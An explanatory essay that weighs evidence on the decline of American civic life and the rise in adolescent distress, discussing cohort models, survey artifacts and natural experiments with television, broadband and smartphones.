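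The team expected cohort effects to explain the increases and tested this with hierarchical models. The results for adults matched that expectation. The estimated rate of depressive episodes was 7.3% for people born in 1982 and 12.8% for those born in 1997, while the period effect rose only from 9.3% in 2009 to 10.1% in 2017. Among adolescents, however, the rise appeared mainly as a period effect, from 8.8% in 2006 to 14.8% in 2017.

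The same change in society could look like a period effect in one sample and a cohort effect in another. If something began to harm everyone under 26 in 2012 but did not affect older people, everyone in a sample of teenagers would be affected in the same years, which would look like a period effect. In a sample of adults, only the most recently born would be affected, which would look like a cohort effect. The usual model has separate terms for age, period and cohort but none for an event whose effect depends on people's age when it happens, and Fosse and Winship note that adding such terms makes the identification problem worse. Yet the smartphone thesis is about that kind of event, as is Skocpol's suggestion that the upheavals of the 1960s affected young adults most.

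Anderson, Halfon and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed Signals in Child and Adolescent Mental Health and Well‐Being Indicators*, used the intrinsic estimator on other surveys and put more weight on period effects. One measure was the share of high-school students aged 14 to 19 who said they had felt so sad or hopeless for two weeks that they stopped their usual activities. The period effect was 13.7 percentage points higher in 2019 than in 2009, while the cohort effects ranged only from −2.8 to 1.8 points. For adults aged 18 to 25, the measure was days of poor mental health in the past month. By 2019 the period effect was about two days above the average for the whole series, and the cohort effects for people born in 1998 and 2000 were about 0.4 days each.

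Anderson and colleagues think a sustained exposure common to both age groups caused the rise. They also argue that the lack of cohort effects among adolescents casts doubt on slow generational causes such as overprotective parenting. That argument depends heavily on the intrinsic estimator. The period rise was about 1.4 points a year. If sadness grew by an extra 0.7 points with each year of age, or only about 3.5 points between 14 and 19, half of the rise would move from period to cohort. Few people know the effect of ageing on teenage sadness precisely enough to rule that out. The sum of the period and cohort slopes is the same whatever the age effect, and it shows that students of the same age were much more likely to report sadness in 2019 than in 2009.

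The results for young adults differ from those of Twenge and colleagues, who attributed most of the change to cohort. But the two teams used different surveys, outcomes, age ranges and statistical methods, so we can't tell from their disagreement which explanation is right. *Depressive Symptoms in Adolescence and Young Adulthood* leaves open how far the recent rise will follow these cohorts into adulthood. Later surveys could help answer this if distress stays unusually high among people who were teenagers in the 2010s but not among those born a few years earlier. That would be a bend in the trend across cohorts, which no choice of k can remove.

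### What a sudden break can show

A sudden jump in a national series is more informative than a steady trend, because tilting the trend lines for age, date and birth cohort cannot produce it. The jump shows when something changed, but the cause might be anything that changed at about the same time, including the survey itself. Anderson and colleagues warn that a redesign of their young-adult survey between 2010 and 2011 makes figures from before and after hard to compare. Many analysts date the worsening of adolescent mental health from 2012, very soon after that redesign.

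Timing can rule out some explanations. Twenge and colleagues doubted that the economic cycle was to blame, since unemployment was falling while depression rose. But they said the cause was unknown, and Anderson and colleagues concluded that existing population data could not settle which of many social developments was responsible. Social media might harm teenagers directly, they suggest, or might make them more anxious about problems such as climate change, and both effects could start in the same year.

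The analyst also chooses the start year, the lag and the outcome. *Time trends in self-reported depressive symptoms, prescription of antidepressants, sedatives and hypnotics* reports that depressive symptoms among Norwegian girls aged 14 to 17 rose most between 2006 and 2012, from 16.7% to 22.3%. This rise came too early for someone who expects the harm to begin in 2012, but someone who starts with the spread of Facebook a few years earlier could count it as support. The lag is just as flexible. Twenge and colleagues found that depression rose later among adults than among adolescents, and suggested that older people had adopted smartphones later. That may be true, but they proposed the delay after seeing the data.

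An analyst who can choose the start year, lag and outcome is likely to find a match by chance. Three possible start years, three lags and four outcomes give 36 combinations. If each had a 5% chance of matching by luck, independently of the others, the probability of at least one match would be 84%. Real outcomes overlap, so the true probability would be lower, but still far above 5%.

### Stronger uses of timing

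A difference-in-differences comparison is more convincing when a technology reaches places at different dates (staggered adoption). If three regions get a technology in 2004, 2007 and 2010, and distress rises two years after each date, a national recession in 2008 cannot explain the pattern. Another cause would have to reach the regions in the same order and at the same intervals.

Even then, researchers need to choose the comparison group carefully. Suppose that a technology adds one point of distress for each year since its arrival, and that it reaches one town in 2004 and another in 2007. Between 2006 and 2008, distress rises by two points in the early town and by one point in the late town. A researcher who used the early town as the comparison would conclude that the technology had reduced distress in the late town by one point. Comparing each newly connected town only with towns that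 don't have the technology yet avoids this error.

The study of three Canadian towns that Putnam cited is a small example of using the dates when television arrived. Community activity fell among people of all ages. An effect like that would make every generation less active at once, but Putnam attributed most of the American decline to differences between generations.

If only one place adopts a technology, researchers can compare it with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other places that closely matches its earlier history. Suppose distress scores in a region were 20, 22 and 24 before the technology arrived. Over the same period, one region without it scored 18, 20 and 22, and another scored 24, 26 and 28. Giving two-thirds of the weight to the lower region and one-third to the higher one reproduces 20, 22 and 24. If those two regions then reach 24 and 30, the synthetic control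 reaches 26, so a score of 29 in the region with the technology would suggest an effect of three points. Researchers can run the same calculation on regions without the technology to see how often a gap that large appears by chance. The method fails once every suitable comparison region has the technology, and a local event in the region being studied could still produce the gap.

Researchers can also register a prediction, with its start year, lag and outcome, before they see the data, which limits their freedom to adjust these details afterward. Putnam made a similar but informal prediction in 1995, when he wrote that, without a dramatic upturn, Americans would join, trust and vote even less in 2010. The analysis of surveys up to 2010 found a considerable fall in trust but comparatively stable membership of formal groups.

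However, the fall in trust does little to support his generational explanation. Fosse and Winship note that straight-line forecasts are the same whichever solution one chooses, so an explanation based on ageing and a national decline would have predicted it too. A registered prediction is most useful when rival explanations predict different results. For example, to test whether smartphones cause depression in adults, researchers could state in advance how much depression should rise, and how many years after adoption, in places where adults got smartphones early and in places where they got them late.

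## Later tests of the civic decline claim

Soon after Putnam's first articles appeared, other social scientists went back to the surveys to check whether there had been a decline. The sociologist Pamela Paxton used the General Social Survey from 1975 to 1994 to measure trust separately from association. According to *Americans Trust Each Other Less, But Still Trust Institutions* (1999), Ohio State University's press release on her study, trust in other people fell by about 10% over the period. She found no evidence that Americans belonged to fewer groups or spent fewer evenings with friends and neighbours.

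Trust in organised religion, education and the federal government at first seemed to have fallen too, but the decline disappeared when Paxton adjusted for scandals. For example, trust in religion dropped in 1988, the year after a scandal involving the television evangelist Jim Bakker, and later recovered. Her adjustment is fair if scandals occur at a steady rate, but if they become more frequent, it also removes part of a real decline.

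The split between trust and joining raises doubts about Putnam's theory as well as his figures. In his 1995 lecture, Putnam presumed that the more people connect with others, the more they trust them, and he found the two strongly correlated across individuals, American states and countries. But if trust can fall for twenty years while membership holds steady, whatever lowered trust need not have reduced membership. April Clark, the political scientist who saw little sign of a generational fall in trust, found a similar split in surveys up to 2012, with trust falling the most.

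### How large was the fall?

Without Putnam's adjustment for schooling, the fall in membership looks small. The average American belonged to 1.77 groups in 1975 and 1.61 in 1994, a drop of 9%, according to *Inaccurate, Exceptional, One-Sided or Irrelevant?* (Stolle and Hooghe, 2004), a review of the debate. The adjustment makes the fall steeper because it also counts the increase that Putnam expected more schooling to bring.

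The political scientist Norman Nie and two colleagues argued that nobody should have expected that increase. In their view, education makes people politically active partly by raising their rank among their neighbours, and only a limited number of people can rank near the top. Suppose a town of 100 adults has ten committee seats, all held by its ten graduates. A generation later the town has 20 graduates, who still hold all ten seats. A researcher who compares the two generations of graduates will report that their engagement has halved, even though the same number of seats are filled.

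Stolle and Hooghe answer that this argument works for leaders but not for ordinary members, because the number of school board directors is limited and the number of bowling leagues is not. That seems right, so Putnam's adjusted figures probably exaggerate the loss of committee members and officers, and are a better guide to the loss of people who only attended.

The fall in voter turnout is one of the best documented trends, but the denominator used to measure it is flawed. The Census Bureau divides the votes cast by all residents of voting age, including those who are not eligible to vote. Non-citizens rose from 2% of that population in 1966 to 8% in 2000. If 51% of citizens voted in both years, and non-citizens were the only ineligible residents, the official rate would drop from 50% to 47% even though citizens were just as likely to vote. Michael McDonald and Samuel Popkin, the political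 scientists who raised the point, thought this problem explained most of the apparent decline.

Another weakness of surveys is that people who join groups are also more willing to answer them. Imagine a country where half of all adults belong to a club at the time of two surveys. In the first, 90% of members and 70% of non-members respond, and in the second, 80% and 40% do. Members' share of the sample rises from 56% to 67% even though membership has not changed. Response rates in the American National Election Studies fell from 80% in the 1960s to about 60% in 2000, so later surveys of that kind probably overstate participation and hide some of the decline. The General Social Survey's response rate rose, so it exaggerates the fall in membership if the additional respondents were less civic-minded.

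*Understanding the American Decline in Social Capital, 1952-1998*, by the economists Costa and Kahn (2002), compared about ten datasets, mostly on people aged 25 to 54. The levels reported by different surveys differed far more than any one survey changed over time. In 1990 a Gallup survey found that 54% of adults had volunteered in the past year, while a Census Bureau survey a year earlier had found 20%. The Census Bureau's own series for 25- to 54-year-olds moved only from 29% in 1974 to 26% in 1989. Joining two different surveys into one trend could therefore produce an apparent collapse or boom in volunteering.

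Costa and Kahn kept each survey separate and found that the answer depended on the activity:

| Activity, people aged 25 to 54 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to any group | 77% (1974) | 72% (1994) |
| Belongs to a church group | 40% (1974) | 31% (1994) |
| Belongs to a professional group | 15% (1974) | 23% (1994) |
| Sees neighbours socially more than once a month | 43% (1974) | 30% (1998) |
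| Entertains at home at least 12 times a year (married people) | 41% (1975) | 20% (1998) |
| Whole family usually eats dinner together (married people) | 44% (1977) | 26% (1998) |

Evenings with friends and relatives did not decline. Costa and Kahn concluded that earlier writers had overstated the loss of social capital, and the table supports their conclusion for formal groups, since almost all of the fall in membership was in church groups. Churchgoing had begun to decline earlier, and Putnam had reported in The American Prospect that attendance fell by roughly 15% during the 1960s. The sharpest losses were in dinners and invitations at home. The figures for these come from the same marketing survey that Putnam used, so they confirm his reading of it but are not independent evidence.

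Membership rolls can also overstate decline. Putnam emphasized the fall in parent-teacher association membership. But the critics whom Stolle and Hooghe review pointed out that many local chapters had left the national body, and their parents still met without being included in the national count. It is unclear how far looser groups like these have replaced the old ones, because much of the evidence for them is anecdotal.

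### Americans with nobody to confide in

*Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) reported a much larger loss between the 1985 and 2004 rounds of the General Social Survey. Interviewers had asked people to name those with whom they had discussed "matters important to you" over the past six months. The share who named nobody rose from 10.0% in 1985 to 24.6% in 2004. The average number of confidants fell from 2.94 to 2.08, and the most common answer changed from three to none. People lost more confidants outside the family than within it.

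McPherson and colleagues warned that the data might overestimate the number of isolated people, but newspapers and a popular book still picked up the finding. Pew Research Center's *Social Isolation and New Technology* (2009) recounts that the researchers also suggested the internet and mobile phones might have played a part, so people soon used the finding as evidence in an argument about technology.

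In *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* (2009), the sociologist Claude Fischer argued that the change was an artifact of the survey. He first compared the result with other answers to the same survey. The share of Americans who never spent an evening with friends was 10% in the mid-1980s and 9% in the early 2000s. In 2002, only 5% said they had nobody close enough to discuss personal problems with, even when told to leave out colleagues and anyone at home. Of the people who named no confidant in 2004, 80% said in the same interview that they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives.

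Fischer then looked at who had named no confidants. Among respondents who belonged to four or more kinds of organisation, the share rose from 2.8% in 1987, when the survey asked a slightly different version of the question, to 14.9% in 2004. He also looked at married people with postgraduate degrees whom the interviewers had rated as friendly. All 102 such people in the 1980s surveys named at least one confidant, but 18% of the 88 in 2004 named none. It is hard to think of a social change that would leave sociable, educated, married people without confidants.

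Fischer suspected that two problems with the 2004 survey had inflated the number of people who named no confidant. The first was the order of the questions. The question about confidants came near the end of a long interview, just after a section on organisations in which people who reported a membership had to give the group's address and a leader's name and telephone number. Some may have learned to answer "no one" to avoid further questions. But people who belonged to no organisation, and so weren't asked for these details, also named nobody about four times as often as in 1987, so he suspected a technical error as well. When he took the 1985 answers and moved a random fifth of the people in every category to "no names", 27.1% had no confidant, compared with an unweighted figure of 25.0% in 2004.

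By then the survey's staff had found 41 people wrongly recorded as naming nobody. Correcting this changed the estimates only slightly, to 8.1% in 1985 and 22.6% in 2004.

McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009), in *Models and Marginals*, agreed that the 2004 data contained too many zeros but did not agree that the trend was false. If the only problem were a random error that turned some answers into "nobody", as in Fischer's simulation, people who named anyone at all should have named as many confidants in 2004 as in 1985. On the 2006 figures, their average fell from about 3.3 to 2.8. This is a good objection to the random error, but it does not rule out fatigue, since a tired respondent may well give one name instead of four.

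McPherson and colleagues also fitted a zero-inflated Poisson model, which assumes that zeros arise in two ways. Some people really have no confidant, at a rate the model predicts from how many others name one, two or three. The other zeros come from a separate process, such as fatigue or a recording mistake. The model attributed 42 of the 136 zeros in 1985 and 208 of the 356 in 2004 to this second process. After removing those, they estimated that the share of people with no confidant had risen from 6% to 10%, an increase of about 70%, and that the average person had lost about one confidant.

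| Share of Americans with no confidant | 1985 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| McPherson and colleagues, as first published | 10.0% | 24.6% |
| The same, without the 41 miscoded people | 8.1% | 22.6% |
| McPherson and colleagues, without all suspected false zeros | 6% | 10% |
| Fischer, best estimate | about 9% | under 10% |

The two sides now nearly agreed about 2004. They still disagreed mostly about 1985, where one side suspected false zeros and the other took the answers at face value. The 70% rise was also small in absolute terms, at four more people in every hundred.

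The model adjusts for how cooperative people were and how many questions they had skipped. It cannot adjust for the organisation questions, because the 2004 interview had them and the 1985 interview did not. With only these two surveys, any effect the questions had on the number of names cannot be separated from change over the nineteen years.

Later work mostly supported Fischer's doubts, though researchers have not agreed on a single explanation. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin attributed the problem to the interviewers, in a study whose abstract appears in Lewis (2013), in *Buddy system*. Some interviewers in 2004 had recorded improbably high numbers of isolated people, presumably because they failed to press for names. In 2010 the survey tried several versions of the questionnaire, and interviewers' results differed most in the versions where tiredness or learned avoidance was most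 likely.

In *Important Matters in Political Context* (2017), the sociologists Lee and Bearman offer another explanation, based on politics. The 2004 interviews took place during a highly polarised election period, and respondents seem to have taken "important matters" to mean political matters. Partisans named more confidants than people without a party, and the gap was wider than in any other round. Lee and Bearman call inferences of rising isolation from the 2004 survey "unwarranted".

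A 2008 Pew Research Center survey found that isolation had hardly changed since 1985. Only 6% of adults had nobody they discussed important matters with or considered especially significant. Pew also found that discussion networks had shrunk by about a third, and that people who used mobile phones and the internet tended to have larger networks. The reported near-tripling of isolated Americans is therefore very probably false, but Americans may still have fewer confidants than in 1985. Neither result tests the effect of television, which was in nearly every home in both years.

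### What happened where television arrived

Costa and Kahn had some evidence on television from time diaries. Men's viewing rose between 1975 and the 1990s, while women's stayed level. Yet after adjusting for age, schooling and family circumstances, the share of women who visited friends or went to a party on a given day fell by about 15 percentage points between 1975 and 1985, and the share of men by about 8. If extra viewing had kept people at home, men's socializing should have fallen more than women's.

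This counts against the simple version of the thesis, in which each extra hour of television replaces an hour with other people. It is consistent with the generational version, because many of the 25- to 54-year-olds of 1985, born between 1931 and 1960, had grown up with a television, unlike most people of the same ages in 1965.

Stronger tests compare places that got television at different times. Putnam cited a study of three Canadian towns from *The Impact of Television* (1986), edited by the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams. One was a small town in British Columbia, which she called Notel, that could not receive a signal until 1973 because of its location. Her team studied it just before television arrived and again two years later, alongside a similar town with one channel (Unitel) and another with four (Multitel). Before television, Notel's residents took part in more community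 activities than people in the other two towns, and their participation dropped after it arrived.

The design is a difference-in-differences comparison with a single treated town. Reverse causation is unlikely because Notel got television when it did through an accident of reception, not because its community life was already fading. But a closed dance hall or the departure of a few energetic organisers between 1973 and 1975 could have caused some of the drop, and two years is too short to tell a lasting loss from the novelty of television. The study shows that television can draw people away from local events in a small town, but Putnam's claim about the United States needed much more evidence.

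In *Television and Voter Turnout* (2006), the economist Matthew Gentzkow compared American cities that got television at different times, partly because of the Second World War and a federal freeze on new station licences from 1948 to 1952. His difference-in-differences estimates indicate that television lowered turnout enough to account for a quarter to a half of the national decline since the 1950s.

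Gentzkow's estimate is the best evidence that television did political harm in America. The share of the decline in turnout it attributes to television happens to match the share Putnam had guessed in 1995 for the decline in social capital as a whole, but the mechanism is different. Gentzkow found that people read fewer newspapers, listened to less radio and knew less about politics once television arrived. The effect was largest in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered and television mostly ignored. Americans seem to have voted less because they swapped an informative medium for an entertaining one, which could happen without anyone leaving a club.

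Gentzkow's estimate that television explains a quarter to a half of the decline in turnout also depends on which population turnout is measured against. If McDonald and Popkin are right, the true decline was smaller. His estimate in percentage points would probably change little, because counting non-citizens distorts the figures alike for areas that got television early and late, unless non-citizens settled disproportionately in one of them. Television would then explain a larger share of the decline.

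The closest study of television's effect on social groups themselves comes from Indonesia. In *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (2009), the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 villages in East and Central Java, where mountains block the signal to some villages but not to others nearby. For each additional television channel a village could receive, people spent on average about 14 more minutes a day on television and radio, the village had about 7% fewer kinds of social group, and the average adult attended about 11% fewer group meetings. People in villages with better reception also reported less trust.

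Villages behind mountains may differ from others in ways that matter, such as distance from a town. Olken adjusted for geography and checked the result against a second source of variation, the arrival of private channels in the 1990s. The two approaches gave similar results, so a hidden difference between villages is a less likely explanation.

Putnam feared that a decline in social capital would make government work less well. Olken measured how much villagers discussed in public meetings and how much money went missing from a village road project. Better television reception reduced social life in the villages but made no detectable difference to either measure.

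It would be a mistake to apply the Javanese numbers to America, because Javanese villagers belonged to dense networks of neighbourhood savings clubs, prayer groups and work parties, so there was more for television to displace. If 14 minutes of viewing a day reduces meetings by 11%, an hour would reduce them by nearly half if the effect grew in proportion, but nothing in the study shows that it does. The study does establish, far better than Putnam's surveys could, that the link between viewing and joining does not exist only because solitary people choose television.

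*Broadband Internet and Social Capital* (2022), by Andrea Geraci, Mattia Nardotto and two colleagues, applies a similar test to a newer technology, broadband in Britain. The speed of an old copper telephone line falls quickly with its length, so two similar households could have very different internet connections depending on their distance from the local exchange. The study combined a map of the network with surveys that followed the same people from 1997 to 2017. People with faster connections became less likely to take part in civic and political organisations. For every 1.8 kilometres closer to the exchange, involvement in political parties fell by 19%. The study found no significant effect on contact with family and friends.

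The American decline began decades before broadband, so the effect found in Britain cannot explain it. But the British result resembles some of the American figures, with participation in organisations falling while friendships held up. It also suggests that home entertainment competes with meetings whatever the device, which is closer to Putnam's idea than to Gentzkow's explanation about newspapers. Economists have since used differences in internet access to study mental health as well.

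None of these studies tests the central part of Putnam's thesis, that children who grew up with television became less civic adults. Williams looked at a town two years after television arrived, and Gentzkow's turnout figures cover whole areas, which mix voters who were 50 when television arrived with voters who were five. Researchers could test the claim by comparing people born in the same year in cities that got television early and late, asking them in middle age how many groups they belong to. But the late cities caught up within a few years, so childhood exposure would differ little, and many of the children later moved away.

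### Putnam's later views

By 2005 Putnam had widened his explanation. In a retrospective for The American Prospect, he said that later research had supported many of his hypotheses but that he had overlooked three important factors: growing inequality, growing diversity and the decay of organisations that mobilise people. In 1996 Skocpol had urged him to consider the last of these.

Costa and Kahn measured wage inequality in each metropolitan area and found that its rise accounted for about 77% of the fall in volunteering among men between 1974 and 1989, half of the fall among women and about a third of the fall in group membership. Putnam had set economic causes aside partly because rich and poor Americans withdrew alike, but inequality within a city could discourage both groups if people prefer to join clubs with others like themselves. In line with this, inequality predicted membership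 of sports, hobby and church groups better than membership of professional bodies, where members need not mix much.

The evidence for inequality is no firmer than Putnam's was for television. Costa and Kahn tried to reduce the risk of confounding by isolating the part of inequality that came from a city's mix of industries, but the estimates became too imprecise to use. No natural experiment for inequality is as good as the ones for television, so television could look more important because it is easier to study.

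Putnam still defended the claim of decline in 2005, writing that disputes continued "along the margins" but that a broad consensus now accepted it. That overstated the agreement, given Paxton's results and Costa and Kahn's. He had already conceded that the decline was not universal in his conclusion to a 2002 volume on several rich countries, which Stolle and Hooghe quote. There he reported "no general and simultaneous decline in social capital" across the industrial world. Parties and unions had lost members in much of Europe, but other associations had not, and trust rose in Sweden. All these countries had television too, a point Norris had made in 1996 about turnout.

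In *The Upswing* (2020), Putnam and the writer Shaylyn Romney Garrett set the decline in a longer history. They combined measures of economic equality, cooperation between political parties, social solidarity and shared culture, and found that all of them rose from around the start of the twentieth century, peaked in the 1960s and then fell. They did not attribute this to any single cause. The pattern weakens the strongest form of Putnam's earlier thesis about television. Television can't explain a rise that began decades before it existed, though it may have deepened the fall. Incomes and congressional votes turned at about the same time as club membership, which suggests a broader cause or several causes together.

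Recent figures do not show a steady decline. Trust appears to have fallen a long way and then levelled off. In 1972, 46% of adults told the General Social Survey that most people can be trusted, and in 2018, 34% did. The Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in One Another* (2025) also put the share at 34% in 2023–24, though Pew and the General Social Survey interview people differently. Formal volunteering dropped during the pandemic and partly recovered, from 23.2% of Americans in the year to September 2021 to 28.3% two years later, according to estimates that the Census Bureau and the volunteering agency AmeriCorps published in late 2024. Union membership was 9.9% of wage and salary workers in 2024.

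Time spent alone has changed most clearly in the direction Putnam feared. The *World Happiness Report* for 2025 used the American Time Use Survey, which asks people how they spent the whole previous day. It found that about one in four Americans surveyed in 2023 had eaten every meal alone the day before, 53% more than in 2003. Part of the increase may come from more people living alone, but it appeared in every age group and was especially large among the young.

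## The rise in adolescent distress and the timing of smartphones

Critics of smartphones also point out that teenagers see their friends less often. In *iGen* (2017), Twenge noted that this decline had become steeper among American teenagers after about 2010, and that more of them were reporting symptoms of depression. She dated the change to around 2012, when the share of Americans with a smartphone passed 50%. By her count, depressive symptoms rose by 21% among boys and 50% among girls between 2012 and 2015.

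Haidt widened the argument in *The Anxious Generation*. He holds that childhood was "rewired" between 2010 and 2015, when teenagers swapped simple phones for smartphones with front-facing cameras and constant access to Instagram and similar apps. According to Pew, 23% of American teenagers had a smartphone in 2011 and 73% had one by 2015. Haidt finds the same rise in adolescent distress in Canada, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the Nordic countries. He adds that parents had been restricting children's free play since the 1980s and 1990s, which he thinks left children less resilient when smartphones arrived.

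Haidt and Twenge propose several ways in which phones could do the damage:

- Phones cost teenagers sleep. Haidt and Rausch cite a Pew survey in which 45% of American teenagers said that social media hurts the amount they get.
- Time online replaces time with friends.
- Girls compare themselves with the pictures they see. In an internal Meta study covering six countries, one in three teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, though 22% said it improved their body image.
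- Puberty is a sensitive period, when repeated experiences may shape the brain more lastingly. One study that Haidt and Rausch cite found the link between hours of use and poor mental health strongest at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys.

If all this is right, distress should have started rising in the early 2010s in most countries where teenagers got smartphones, and it should have risen more sharply for girls.

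### The American figures

Two government surveys provide the longest comparable series of data on adolescent distress. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asks high-school students every two years about persistent sadness or hopelessness, the measure that Anderson and colleagues analysed. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs the annual survey that Twenge and colleagues used in their cohort analysis. This section uses that survey's figures for major depressive episodes among 12- to 17-year-olds.

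| Year | Persistent sadness or hopelessness (CDC) | Major depressive episode (SAMHSA) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 28% | 8.2% |
| 2013 | 30% | 10.7% |
| 2015 | 30% | 12.5% |
| 2017 | 31.5% | 13.2% |
| 2019 | 37% | 15.7% |
| 2021 | 42% | 20.8% |
| 2023 | 40% | 18.1% |
| 2025 | 33% | 15.1% |

The rise began at different times in the two series. Depressive episodes were already increasing between 2011 and 2013, as Twenge and Haidt would expect. Sadness hardly changed until 2017, then rose by more than five points in two years. It peaked in 2021 at 50% above its 2011 level, as Education Week (2023) reported, but only two of those 14 points of increase had occurred by 2015, when nearly three-quarters of teenagers already had a smartphone. About a third of the rise in depressive episodes had occurred by then. Perhaps the harm takes years to build up, or the apps became more absorbing after 2015, but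 2012 does not stand out as a turning point in the sadness figures alone.

The figures fit the prediction about girls better. Between 2011 and 2021, sadness rose from 36% to 57% among girls and from 21% to 29% among boys. SAMHSA's *Major Depressive Episode or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025) reports yearly averages of 26.0% for girls and 9.8% for boys from 2022 to 2024.

Records of self-harm and suicide are useful because they don't depend on how teenagers answer a questionnaire. In 2017 Melissa Mercado and colleagues at the CDC reported that the rate of emergency visits for self-inflicted injury among girls aged 10 to 14 had nearly tripled, from about 110 per 100,000 in 2009 to about 318 in 2015. The CDC statistician Sally Curtin reported in 2020 that the suicide rate for people aged 10 to 24 was stable until 2007, then rose 57%, from 6.8 per 100,000 that year to 10.7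 in 2018. These records confirm that something got worse, but the rise in suicides started too early to fit the smartphone thesis, since the first iPhone went on sale in 2007 and few teenagers owned a smartphone before 2011.

### How much of the rise comes from measurement

American doctors began checking more teenagers for depression at about the same time. In 2009 the expert panel that advises them on preventive care recommended screening 12- to 18-year-olds, and the health reform of 2010 made insurers pay for it. More screening leads to more diagnoses and sends more teenagers to hospital, even if depression is no more common.

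In October 2015, American hospitals switched to a new system of diagnostic codes. Under the old system, staff used a separate code to record whether an injury was deliberate, and they often left it out. Many of the new codes, such as those for poisoning, include the intent. Suppose a hospital treats 60 deliberate teenage overdoses a year, and staff used to record the intent in half of them. After the switch, its yearly self-harm count would rise from 30 to 60 even if the patients were the same.

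The economists Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie studied New Jersey hospital records from 2008 to 2019 and concluded that changes in screening and coding accounted for much of the recorded rise in suicide-related visits among young people. A jump in hospital visits around 2015, when the codes changed, is therefore weak evidence of rising distress. But their study covers one state, and its finding doesn't extend to the other measures. Mercado and colleagues used an injury surveillance system whose own coders read the hospital notes, and their series ended in 2015, so the new codes cannot explain the rise they found. Neither screening nor coding changes could have raised the number of suicide deaths.

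Teenagers may also have become more willing to admit distress. In 2025, SAMHSA added a survey question about self-harm without suicidal intent. In response, 11.2% of adolescents said they had done it in the past year, 2.9% were unsure and 5.6% did not want to say (SAMHSA, 2026). If half of those who were unsure or did not want to say answered yes in a later year, the rate would rise by about four points without any additional self-harm. In 2023, the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews suggested that awareness campaigns teach some young people to interpret ordinary unhappiness as a disorder, which may then make them feel worse. That would raise reported distress much more than deaths, so it could explain at most part of the recorded rise.

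The choice of start year matters most for suicide. Among Americans aged 15 to 19, the rate was about 11 per 100,000 in 1990, fell to about 7 by 2007 and was back near 12 in 2017. A graph that starts in 2007 shows only the climb from the lowest point in decades. The recent rise is real, but teenagers killed themselves at nearly the same rate before social media, for reasons that researchers still dispute. The start year matters less for the sadness question, because the figure for 2011 was about the same as the one for 1999.

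SAMHSA's survey can't be used to test the other half of Haidt's claim, about anxiety, because it did not include questions about adolescents' anxiety symptoms until 2024. The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* puts the share with moderate or severe symptoms at 19% that year and 18% in 2025.

So the worsening in the 2010s was probably real, and smaller than the steepest graphs of hospital visits suggest.

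### Rival explanations

Odgers reviewed Haidt's book for *Nature* in 2024 and proposed the 2008 financial crisis as one alternative explanation for the rise in distress, since the teenagers of the 2010s grew up in its aftermath. Haidt answers, as Twenge and colleagues did about the economic cycle, that the timing doesn't fit, because American unemployment peaked at 10% in late 2009 and had halved by the end of 2015. He also points to other countries where distress rose. Australia fits Odgers's explanation particularly poorly because it avoided a recession.

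Odgers replies that falling unemployment hides continuing hardship among the poorest fifth of families. That is true, but if that hardship explains the distress, poor teenagers should account for much of it, and SAMHSA's figures for 2022 to 2024 do not fit this well. Depressive episodes were less common among adolescents in families below the poverty line (15.3%) than in families with at least twice that income (18.3%), and the gap remained after adjusting for sex, race and region. Black adolescents also had a lower rate than white adolescents (13.5% against 19.2%), although they are more exposed to racism, another of the harms Odgers lists. These are levels, so they don't show which group's rate rose faster, and poorer teenagers may be less inclined to report symptoms.

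A lag chosen to fit the data is as weak a defense of the crisis explanation as it is of the smartphone explanation. The crisis could have harmed young children who then reached adolescence in the 2010s. A long enough lag would even fit the recent improvement, since most high-school students of 2025 were babies or not yet born in 2008, but nobody predicted that in advance.

Odgers puts more weight on the state of the adults around teenagers. Overdose and suicide deaths rose among middle-aged Americans during these decades, and a parent's addiction or death is a plausible cause of a child's depression. But Twenge and colleagues' analysis found no rise in depression among adults over 25, so there is little evidence of a general worsening among parents in the same survey that shows one among their children. The opioid epidemic was also far worse in the United States than in most of Europe.

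The same objection applies to gun violence and school shootings. *5 Key Facts on Adolescent Mental Health and Substance Use Disorders* (Panchal, 2026) lists exposure to gun violence, along with heavy screen time, loneliness and lost sleep, among the experiences tied to poor mental health in adolescents. Guns may help explain why the American suicide rate is high, but they cannot explain the rise in distress in Norway.

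Smartphones fit the spread of distress across several rich countries better than any of these rival explanations. This is the best argument on Haidt's side but, as with Putnam's turning point, a proposed cause can fit the dates without being responsible. The comparison also leaves out possible causes that nobody has yet measured well, such as pressure at school or a change in how young people talk about their feelings. These could have spread between countries as fast as the phones did, and partly through them.

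### A worldwide change or a regional one

For countries outside the English-speaking world, Haidt and Rausch rely mainly on PISA, the survey and test of 15-year-olds that the OECD runs in dozens of countries. Between 2015 and 2018, life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of the 47 countries and territories with data. It rose significantly only in South Korea and showed no significant change in the other six. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018. These results count heavily against purely American causes. They are less useful for dating the change, because the comparison of life satisfaction starts in 2015, at the end of the period in which Haidt says childhood was rewired, and so cannot show whether satisfaction was already falling.

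The 2026 World Happiness Report, in which Haidt and Rausch published their case, also contains strong evidence against a worldwide effect. Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026), in *International evidence on happiness and social media*, used Gallup polls in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10. People under 25 gave higher ratings in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, their average rating fell by 0.86 points. Of the ten regions, only that group and Western Europe showed a fall among the young, both in absolute terms and relative to adults.

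The two datasets can both be accurate. PISA covers 15-year-olds over three years, while the Gallup comparison covers ages 15 to 24 over more than a decade, in which many countries grew much richer. Rising incomes in Eastern Europe, for example, could hide some harm from phones. Comparing the young with their elders only partly solves that problem, because growth may have helped the young more.

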